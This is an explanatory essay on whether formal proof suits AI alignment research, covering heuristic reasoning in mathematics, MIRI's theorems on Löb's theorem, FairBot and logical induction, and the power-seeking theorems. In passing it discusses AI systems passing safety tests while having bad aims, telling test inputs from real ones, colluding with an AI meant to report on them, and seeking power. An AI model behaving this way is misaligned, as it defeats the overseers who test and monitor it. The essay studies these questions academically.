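# Formal proof as a standard of evidence for mathematicians and theorists entering AI alignment research

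## What a proof establishes and what alignment research asks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some of its questions are everyday ones, such as whether an assistant tells its users the truth as far as it can. Others are about machines nobody has built yet, such as whether a system far more capable than its designers would let them correct it. The field borrows from machine learning, philosophy and economics. It has attracted mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists from early on, with more arriving in 2026. Their disciplines count a result as established only when somebody has proved it. Researchers disagree about whether that standard suits alignment, and much of the disagreement concerns what a proof can be about.

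Most of the systems at issue are trained neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a large number of adjustable constants called weights. A very simple one takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W₁, replaces every negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second table W₂, so that f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x). A large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, applies many more such operations in sequence to text encoded as numbers. Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, then repeatedly measures the network's error on a batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The result is a file of billions of numbers that performs the task, with no explanation of how. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes modern AI as having progressed largely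 this way, by pursuing performance with limited understanding of why the results work. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding the algorithm its weights carry out.

A network is in one respect an ideal subject for theorems, since it is a fully specified function. A theorem about it would have the form "for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) has property P", but both P and X present difficulties. Nobody has a definition of "honest" or "harmless" that takes a piece of text and returns yes or no. There are also too many inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^4699 possible prompts of a thousand fragments, so even when P is precise, a case-by-case proof is possible only in principle. Much of what people care about also can't be determined from any single output, because it depends on what happens in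 the world afterwards or on what the system would have done in circumstances that never arose.

### What a proof settles

A formal proof is a chain of deductions from stated assumptions in which a reader, or a computer program such as Lean, can check every step. Mathematicians publish looser proofs. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) compares the typical research article to a blueprint, detailed enough to convince experts that a formal proof exists.

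An agreed standard of proof can settle disagreements in mathematics in a way that seldom happens in alignment research. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, show the value of such a standard with an example from 2011, when Edward Nelson announced that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, contradict one another. Although his claim was far outside the mainstream, critics resolved the matter by pointing to a subtle flaw in the argument, which Nelson accepted before withdrawing the claim.

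People who have grown up with this can come to treat a claim as worthless, or a problem as not worth working on, unless a proof can settle it. Call this the proof-or-nothing standard. It has three strengths, and it is easy to slide between them:

- believe only what somebody has proved;
- publish as a result only what you have proved;
- work only on what a proof could settle.

Gowers does not follow two of these rules but leaves the third alone. In 2023 he gave the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, at least a 90% chance of being true, so he does not limit belief to what has been proved. He also reports that pure mathematicians "accept" a statement if and only if somebody has proved it, which is the rule about publication, and he shows no sign of wanting to change it. The paper where he reports this is a long inquiry into how mathematicians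 judge plausibility, a question no theorem could settle.

Requiring proof can restrict what someone entering alignment research publishes, believes or works on, and these restrictions do very different amounts of harm. Restricting publication does little harm if conjectures and experiments can still appear, labeled as such. Restricting belief leaves a person with no opinion on matters that must be decided anyway, such as whether to release a model. Restricting work is probably the most harmful, because it rules out questions before anyone has examined them, including all those that nobody has yet managed to state.

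### From the theorem to the system

A correct proof can prove the wrong thing. The specification gap is the difference between the statement somebody proved and the property people care about. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The natural numbers here are usually taken to start at 1. If an AI system sets the problem up in Lean with zero allowed, then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ is a counterexample, and the system can return a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. Every step of that proof is valid, but the theorem was mistranslated into Lean, and proof checkers don't check the translation.

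Mathematicians faced a much larger version of this worry in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that before the checks were complete, the Oxford number theorist James Maynard put the odds of the proof being correct at 98 to 99%, but warned that verification had to show it proved the intended hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and separate programs then validated the proof. The comparison was possible because Mathlib already held a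 statement that number theorists recognise as the Riemann hypothesis, but it has no such entry for "this assistant does not deceive its users".

Some of the gap comes from the kind of claim a theorem makes. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input or system in a stated class, including ones an adversary picks, while an average-case claim holds on average over a stated distribution. For example, the simplex algorithm, a standard method for allocating limited resources under linear constraints, is fast on the problems people use it for, yet theorists can construct inputs on which it takes exponential time. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference by proving that the algorithm is fast on average once a little random noise is added to any input. Which kind of claim matters for an AI system depends on whether anyone is searching for bad inputs. A result that relies on random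 noise doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the exact input. But asking for the strongest guarantee may produce only a vacuous bound, a proved limit too weak to be useful, such as "accuracy is at least 0%".

There is also a gap between a theorem's assumptions and the real system. Mathematicians work with conditional results too. Take a path of n steps on a square grid that never visits the same point twice. On average its ends should lie about n^(3/4) apart, but Gowers explains that mathematicians have derived this estimate only by assuming conformal invariance, a kind of large-scale symmetry that is plausible but unproved. Conformal invariance is a mathematical statement, so someone may prove it one day. But if a theorem assumes that an AI agent always picks the action with the highest expected payoff, or that tomorrow's inputs will resemble the training data, checking whether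 that holds for a particular machine in a particular setting requires observation, not just more mathematics.

### How mathematicians come to believe things

Even in pure mathematics, proof is not the only measure of progress. In the classic statement of this view, the 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston rejects the picture of a profession that turns axioms into theorems, and asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. His most telling evidence comes from early in his career, when he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual forbidding style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, although by his account plenty of approachable questions remained. He had given people answers without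 the understanding they wanted. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to write down how he actually thought, in notes that he mailed to about 1,200 people. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, makes the same complaint about proofs that machines can verify but nobody can explain.

Thurston had a stake in the debate. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his work as an example of intuition running ahead of published proof, and he wrote his essay in reply. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that he had steered away from what they thought mattered, "truth in advertising" and getting a proof into the written record. Thurston denied wanting any weaker standard of proof. His essay is good evidence that proof is not the purpose of mathematics,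 but it is no evidence that mathematicians can do without it.

Gowers argues that research would be impossible without judgements about whether unproved statements are true. A mathematician trying to get from P to Q looks for an intermediate statement R, and has to guess which of several candidates is true before spending months on it. His most striking example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. It was unproved when he wrote, but he thought the evidence left virtually no room for doubt. Computers had checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost all numbers are larger than that.

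Better evidence comes from treating the primes as if they were random. Near a large number n, about one number in log n is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. If whether one term of a sum is prime were independent of whether the other is, an even number N would be a sum of two primes in roughly N / (2(log N)²) ways, or about 19,000 ways for ten million. Corrections for small divisors refine the estimate. For instance, even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size. The actual counts fit the corrected formula closely.

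This is a heuristic argument, meaning a deductive-style argument that uses unproved default assumptions (here, independence) and that new considerations can overturn. Such an argument can give a numerical estimate for a question that proof cannot settle. It cannot rule out structure that nobody has noticed, as another of Gowers's examples shows. The value of e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a million-millionth of a whole number for reasons to do with a special property of 163. Anyone who didn't know the relevant number theory would bet heavily against its being that close.

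How far should a successful test move one's confidence? Following George Pólya, who wrote on plausible reasoning in the 1950s, Gowers uses a form of Bayes's rule. If A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then

P(A given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)].

Suppose A implies B, and A starts with a probability of 50%. If B had only a 1% chance of holding with A false, learning that B is true raises A to 99%. If B had a 90% chance of holding anyway, A rises only to about 53%. Learning that ten million is a sum of two primes is therefore weak evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, because there are so many primes below ten million that some pair was almost certain to add up to it. A close match between thousands of counts and a formula is strong evidence. The same reasoning applies to AI safety tests. If a system with bad aims would pass a test as easily as one with good aims, passing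 is almost no evidence that a system's aims are good.

Gowers thinks these judgements rest on a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, later built a formal conjecture on the idea. If the digit 7 stopped appearing in π after some point, there would have to be an explanation, and nobody has seen a hint of one. On this reading, "π's digits are almost certainly evenly spread" is a claim about which arguments are likely to exist. DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, finds this puzzling because, on a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, a great many logical truths have only exponentially long proofs, and a proof that long is hardly a good reason for anything. Either mathematicians somehow keep finding truths that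 have manageable proofs, or good reasons and manageable proofs don't always go together. DeDeo suggests that mathematicians adjust their definitions until the interesting facts become provable. That would be awkward for alignment, because ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce error and does nothing to favour networks whose properties have short proofs.

*Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), a philosopher's commentary, sets out Tao's three stages in how a mathematician learns to combine intuition and rigor. In the pre-rigorous stage, students work with pictures and examples, such as slopes and areas in calculus. In the rigorous stage, they redo everything with exact definitions. In the post-rigorous stage, intuition returns, corrected by the training. Tao's advice page, *On requests for career advice*, warns that many people discard their intuition partway through and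 never recover it. The move to the post-rigorous stage also gets little formal teaching; *a tale of two rigours* describes the usual method as pairing students with supervisors and hoping that they pick something up. So a mathematician who has just finished a degree may well enter alignment research with the habits of the rigorous stage and little practice at the next one.

Defenders of the stricter standard can fairly point out that none of these people has given up proof as the final test. Tao's ideal is a state in which every heuristic argument suggests its rigorous counterpart. Klowden and Tao recall that mathematicians reacted largely negatively to Jaffe and Quinn's proposal for an organised speculative branch of the field, partly because they had seen how bad mathematics gets when the standard slips. Klowden and Tao also repeat a remark that mathematicians must earn credibility by proving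 hard theorems before they can risk it on speculation.

The objection is right about mathematics, where researchers can trust their hunches because proofs regularly test them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Gowers put the probability that the Riemann hypothesis was true at 90% or more, and that when a proof arrived three years later, the conclusion surprised nobody. Alignment researchers rarely get such tests, because many of their claims have no precise statement to prove, and where one exists, the proof is often out of reach. Waiting to see whether a powerful system turns out badly is also a poor way to test their predictions.

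### Evidence where the final test is missing

Sometimes the obstacle is the question itself, and deconfusion is the work of turning a vague question into one that people can state and reason about without contradiction. Simons Foundation's *Shadows of Evidence* gives the example of a continuous curve that joins a point inside a closed loop to a point outside it. Under one definition of "inside", the curve must cross the loop by definition, and under another, this needs a proof. Mathematicians did similar work on their whole field between about 1900 and 1930. As Tao recounts, they had worked for centuries without saying exactly what a set was, until Russell's paradox showed that the informal notion contradicted itself, and the repair produced the foundations they still use. The word "want" in "What does this network want?" is arguably as poorly defined as "set" was around 1900. Deconfusion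 does not answer a question, though, and it is hard for the people doing it to tell whether it has worked, because a definition can be consistent and still miss what people were worried about. The usual sign of success is that other researchers can use the definition in their own work.

Empirical evidence is what researchers learn by training, testing or measuring actual systems. Its advantage over any argument is that it concerns the real network and needs no assumption about how the network works inside. A single failure refutes the claim that a model never does something, while even a very long run of successes only supports it. The number of primes below n is less than a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, for every n that anyone has checked directly, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. DeDeo uses this example against Gowers. The same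 caution applies to anyone who tests a model on a million prompts and infers its behaviour on the rest, or the behaviour of its successor.

The main difficulty is that the successor system does not exist yet. In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi compared the field to looking for a cure for a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine and no way to try a drug. Scientists normally test a model against the world, and engineers build something, watch it fail and fix it. Both methods still help in alignment, but only through analogies between present systems and future ones, so they lose the privileged position they have in other fields. Shimi concluded that researchers should use every way of producing knowledge they can find and say which one they are using.

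Shimi's favourite source of methods for alignment research was theoretical computer science, because its practitioners are good at extracting knowledge from unpromising places. One such method is reduction, which shows that a problem is hard by showing that an easier version of it is already hard. Shimi applied it to a dispute about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people want once somebody optimises it strongly. Critics object that human values shift over time, so there is no fixed target for a measure to miss. Shimi replied that a moving target is presumably harder to hit than a fixed one, so the difficulty of hitting a fixed target carries over. This reply does not settle the dispute, but critics can see which step they would need to challenge.

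Another method is the barrier result. Complexity theorists have not settled whether P equals NP (whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quickly solvable), but they have proved that certain techniques cannot settle it alone. Shimi gives a similar role to the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that a high level of competence does not confine a system to a small range of goals. Anyone who argues that sufficient intelligence alone would make a machine behave well has to rebut this thesis. The comparison is useful but somewhat overstates the thesis's strength, because the barriers in complexity theory are theorems, while the orthogonality thesis is a philosophical argument that has not been proved.

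Shimi's picture is also out of date in one respect. In 2021 the systems people worried about did not exist, but researchers can now experiment on models that help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They still have to infer how the next model will behave from the one they tested, and nobody has a theorem that justifies that inference.

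## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theorems about ideal agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was among the first groups to treat alignment as a mathematical problem. In the early 2010s nobody knew what kind of program the first very capable AI would be, so MIRI's researchers studied ideal agents, programs that form beliefs and choose actions by rules exact enough to prove things about. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* names three challenges and identifies the most tractable questions in one of them, the search for an agent design that reliably pursues some set of objectives, whatever they are. MIRI wanted agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. A theorem can cover such situations, which tests can't, as long as its assumptions still hold there.

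MIRI called this programme "highly reliable agent design", and it resembled logic more than engineering. Its questions included how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how confident it should be in a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more capable than itself.

MIRI's director, Nate Soares (2018), later gave the fullest statement of the theorems' purpose in *2018 Update*. He wanted to clear up confusion about ideas such as "alignment", so that whoever eventually built powerful AI could understand the problem properly. He did not expect solutions to tell engineers directly how to build a safe system. He borrowed a comparison from MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined people trying to land on the Moon before anyone had worked out calculus or Newton's laws.

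Soares calls this deconfusion, which he describes as reaching the point where people can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he was puzzled about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, he could avoid the confusion because Georg Cantor and others had since 1700 developed concepts that a student can simply learn.

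MIRI's researchers had described their work in similar terms years before Soares did, which is evidence against the suspicion that he found a purpose after the fact for theorems nobody had used. The draft paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* offered only partial solutions to one obstacle, and its stated purpose was to make the deeper problems behind that obstacle easier to point out.

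### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The obstacle concerns an agent that acts only when it has proved an action safe. Suppose it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It should first prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out such a proof.

Take Peano arithmetic, PA for short, as the proof system. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA has a proof of the sentence φ". Since numbers can encode proofs, there is also a sentence of arithmetic, written □φ, which states that such a proof exists. Löb's theorem is then:

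If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that φ is true if it has a proof in PA, then PA proves φ. PA can therefore prove "if it has a proof, it's true" only for sentences it already proves, although most people expect any trustworthy system to establish this for every sentence. When φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Kurt Gödel's result that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

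The proof uses the kind of self-reference Gödel introduced to write a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has a proof too, and so does □ψ, because PA can verify any particular proof. Together these give a proof of φ, and φ follows by the theorem's assumption. This reasoning can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves □ψ → φ. Since that is equivalent to ψ, PA also proves ψ. PA can verify that proof, so it proves □ψ, and therefore φ.

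The agent can therefore justify trusting its successor's proofs only where it has already reached the same conclusions, which defeats the purpose of building something more capable. MIRI's researchers tried replacing proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes how a system can hold beliefs about its own probabilities, accurate to any desired finite precision, without contradicting itself. The paper shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but not how to compute one, and the researchers had not yet established whether it removed the obstacle. In 2018 Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem and that a paper was forthcoming, though he gave no firm date.

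### FairBot

Löb's theorem also has a more encouraging use, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

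The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One possible strategy is to cooperate only with exact copies of oneself, but a single extra space in the opponent's code would prevent cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Yudkowsky and five co-authors proposed FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it.

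When two FairBots meet, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate. Two outcomes look consistent. Either both cooperate, or neither finds a proof and they never cooperate. To see which happens, call the programs A and B, and let φ be the sentence "A and B both cooperate".

1. Suppose PA has a proof of φ. One more step turns it into a proof that B cooperates.
2. A goes through all possible proofs, so it eventually finds that one and cooperates.
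3. B cooperates for the same reason, so φ is true.
4. This argument uses only facts about how the two programs work, and PA can carry it out. So PA ⊢ (□φ → φ).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ. A proof therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Nobody can exploit FairBot either. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will, so FairBot never cooperates with a defector if PA proves only true things about what programs do. The two FairBots don't have to be copies to cooperate, or even be written in the same programming language. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the result deeply surprising, because the regress seems to leave a proof nowhere to start.

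### How long the proofs have to be

FairBot as defined may search forever. Critch (2016), then a researcher at MIRI, analysed a version that always stops, FairBot_k, which considers only proofs of at most k symbols. He needed a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Write □_k φ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ[k] be a sentence about the number k. If the system proves that □_k φ[k] → φ[k] holds for every k above some number, then φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for all large enough k. Applying this to the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" shows that the copies cooperate once k is large enough.

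Nobody has worked out how large the threshold is for a standard proof system, and the computation required could be enormous. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are about 10^130 strings of 100 symbols, so trying them all is infeasible even for short proofs. Levine has posed the problem of finding an explicit polynomial bound, which would show how much computation is enough, not just that some amount is.

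The theorem also had a gap, which went unnoticed for years after Critch's paper appeared in a journal in 2019. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found the gap in July 2026 while checking a list of open problems for Levine, and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean, as part of a library of about 159,000 lines written mostly by AI agents. The Lean proof establishes that the threshold exists but does not compute it.

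Some outcomes don't depend on the threshold. One example is the game between FairBot_k and its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns each program into the other, so they must choose opposite actions. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, whatever the value of k. This result settled a problem that Critch and two colleagues had posed in 2022.

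Certifying that a proof search failed is harder. Suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will itself defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So it defects, but no proof of k symbols or fewer shows that it does. A short certificate that the search had failed would supply such a proof, so the certificate can require more computation than the search did.

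This matters whenever FairBot_k faces an opponent that cooperates only because one of its own proof searches failed. Duclaux and colleagues trace several undecided match-ups to an open question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that no contradiction has a proof of n symbols or fewer. They therefore report their results under both possible answers.

### Prices for unproved statements

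FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, but an agent often has to act while a question is still open. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it gives every mathematical theorem a probability of 1, whether or not anyone has proved it. It therefore can't represent an estimate like the 90% or more that Gowers gave the Riemann hypothesis in 2023.

MIRI's answer was logical induction. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain it as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Every sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it's false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so a probability of 50% on a given day means that it will buy or sell that share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems and settling more of the sentences. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader makes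 unbounded profit using a strategy that runs in polynomial time and limits how much the trader can lose.

Suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is 7" at 15 cents for larger and larger n, and assume that the digits are evenly spread, as is widely believed. A trader could sell one share for each digit, waiting for earlier shares to settle to limit its risk. It would collect 15 cents per share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents. Its total winnings would grow without limit. The definition of a logical inductor rules this out, so the prices must move towards 10 cents unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. They can do so long before anyone computes the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many such properties from the single criterion, including that a logical inductor's prices anticipate proofs it hasn't yet received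 and that it comes to treat its own later reasoning as reliable.

*Logical Induction* (2016) also shows that logical inductors exist, by describing an algorithm for one. For any single trader, one can find prices at which that trader has no reason to trade. The algorithm lists all the traders and merges them into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day. It then sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has nothing worth buying or selling.

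This shows that sensible probabilities for unproved statements can exist and that a computer could in theory produce them. But it does not determine what probability anyone should give a particular conjecture today, because the criterion concerns only the long run. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor, because a trader's extra profit from those days would be finite. The algorithm is also far from practical, because every day it must run a growing list of traders, most of them useless, and search for prices that satisfy their combined demands. The Alignment Research Center later tried a different approach, heuristic estimators.

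### What the theorems gave, and what they left out

Soares thought logical induction mattered because it provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, when a few years earlier nobody could write one down. He considered the algorithm itself unimportant, and called logical induction an interesting hint about why mathematicians say "probably", though not a full answer. FairBot did something similar for cooperation by showing that an apparently hopeless regress has a definite and favourable outcome.

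The theorems also attracted people who could extend them. In *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1*, Critch (2016) says that because of the two results he met many mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists who wanted to know what they could contribute. He offered them further problems, such as defining what it means to control a system by logical means.

These results did not produce a method for trained networks. FairBot needs an opponent whose code supports proofs about its behaviour, and people can read all of a network's weights without being able to prove much about what the network will do. Duclaux and colleagues proved that access to programs adds nothing if each player could switch to a program that acts differently without changing anything the other player can observe. Stable play then leads to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma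 means mutual defection. They point out that testing a system from the outside has this weakness if the system can tell test inputs from real ones.

It is also unclear whether people should want AI systems to cooperate in this way. If one AI's job is to report another's misconduct, cooperation between them is collusion. Duclaux and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma to model this case, so in their work FairBot's success at cooperating is a cause for concern.

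### What outsiders made of it

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, made the most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's work, which it found unusually hard to evaluate. In 2016 it commissioned reviews of five papers and results that MIRI considered its best from the previous two years. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work. Despite "strong reservations", it gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date.

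A year later Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), its staff recalled that they had doubted the value of MIRI's approach and had struggled to judge its technical quality.

Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, gave a more detailed account in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). The case for the research, as he roughly put it, is that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that people may be unable to correct it once it is capable enough. On this argument, designers who lack a satisfying account of how the AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case, but found none that persuaded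 them or seemed to capture MIRI's views.

Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but doubted that better ones would apply to real systems. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix the behaviour of an actual AI system. He gave a mature version of MIRI's programme about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. Allowing for the alternatives, he lowered this to about 10%. His preferred alternative was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

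Dewey also took AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since MIRI stood outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. Dewey believed that MIRI had made a significant advance in the philosophy of decision-making, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. But he noted that the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and that some had found parts of them novel and impressive, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their verdict.

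In a public reply, MIRI's side accepted Dewey's account as a decent summary of its reasons, but reworded the claim about minor mistakes. Soares answered the complaint about usefulness more directly the next year. He agreed that practitioners were not using logical induction, and said they were not supposed to. He expected useful ideas to emerge only after a long period of clarification, and compared MIRI's output to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which James Clerk Maxwell later distilled into a few equations. The analogy assumes that someone will do the same for MIRI's work. It also leaves out that Faraday was an experimenter whose notebooks recorded what he had observed.

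### The turn to software and secrecy

By then MIRI had changed course. It described 2017 as a transitional year, with new projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. Soares said staff were writing software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to training networks by gradient descent. He expected systems built on the principles of the time to be too opaque to align, even if researchers made them much more robust.

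Soares's reasons for the change were largely practical. Previously, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual type of mathematician, whereas the new projects could use good engineers from many backgrounds. MIRI also had more money, and the pace of machine learning had alarmed many of its staff. Work on ideal agents continued alongside the new projects, which Soares did not present as a retreat from theory. He warned that anyone who found logical induction unappealing would probably dislike the new work too.

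MIRI also decided to keep most new results private by default. Soares worried that a real understanding of optimisation might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. He reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider this risk first. He also saw little use in explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders. He expected the policy to make hiring and fundraising harder and to deprive MIRI of useful criticism.

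### Too much formality, or the right use of it?

One diagnosis of MIRI's record is that the group demanded too much formality, but whether that is fair depends partly on what the formality was for. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* separates two arguments for the programme. The first is that clearer concepts would help developers predict and fix safety problems, which doesn't require exact equations. The second is that a precise theory would let people build an agent they understood, which does require them. Soares's 2018 statements mostly support the first argument, and if that was the goal, many of the theorems may have been more exact than necessary.

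Still, MIRI did not follow the proof-or-nothing standard. Its central belief, that catastrophe was likely without this kind of understanding, rested on an informal argument. It published partial solutions and described them as partial. It also worked on questions it could not yet state. Soares, for instance, wondered what it means for a system to reason about the real world rather than only about a board, as a Go program does, and admitted he didn't know how to phrase the question without confusion.

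Formality probably influenced which of these questions MIRI made progress on. One defender of the research compared it to searching under the streetlight first, since deterministic programs in formal systems are the easiest to prove things about, and hoped that the findings would hold in messier settings. FairBot does still work with limited computing power, at least in principle. But MIRI paid little attention to neural networks mainly because it judged that they would be too opaque to align, not because of a taste for proof. Today's most capable systems are all built from trained networks, so that judgement seems to have set MIRI back, even if the worry about opacity was reasonable.

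The results in logic fit very well with the opposite diagnosis, that MIRI was right to use formality to find out what it did not understand. Without Löb's theorem, it seems trivial for an agent to trust a successor that uses the same axioms, and two FairBots seem stuck. Both impressions are wrong, and it is hard to see how anyone would have discovered this without writing the definitions down.

A proof that MIRI had removed a confusion could not show that the confusion mattered for aligning real systems. Soares conceded that the case for its importance rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. The best available check was whether other people found the concepts useful. Most AI researchers did not, although game theorists and logicians were still extending FairBot in 2026. MIRI largely gave up that check on its later results by keeping them private.

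## The power-seeking theorems and their author's later doubts

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro conjectured that very intelligent, goal-directed machines would try to gain power because it would help them achieve their goals. Bostrom later generalized this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Sceptics, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, thought the worry came from attributing human instincts to machines.

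The debate was largely informal until 2019, when Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the paper in 2021. Its critics, who now include the lead author, Alexander Turner, generally accept the proof but dispute what it shows about AI systems.

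Like MIRI's theorems, the result concerns ideal agents. They act in a Markov decision process, a world with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the present state, the agent's action and sometimes chance. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal for a reward function if no other policy yields more total reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's contribution to that total by γ (gamma), so if γ is 1/2, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter.

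### Counting reward functions

Suppose an agent can go left to a final state A, where it stays forever. It can also go right to a fork, and from there to either of two other final states, B and C. Let γ be so close to 1 that only the reward in the final state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
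| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |

Going right is optimal in four of the six orders. None of these reward functions rewards having a choice. Going right is optimal more often because two of the three final states that could have the highest reward are on that side. With 1,000 final states on the right, going left would be optimal in only one of every 1,001 orders.

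The result depends on how much the agent values future reward. Turner's introduction to the theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes nearly the same game, in which an agent can eat candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. When γ is close to 0, the agent compares only candy with waiting, and each is optimal for half the reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the share that favors waiting rises to two-thirds.

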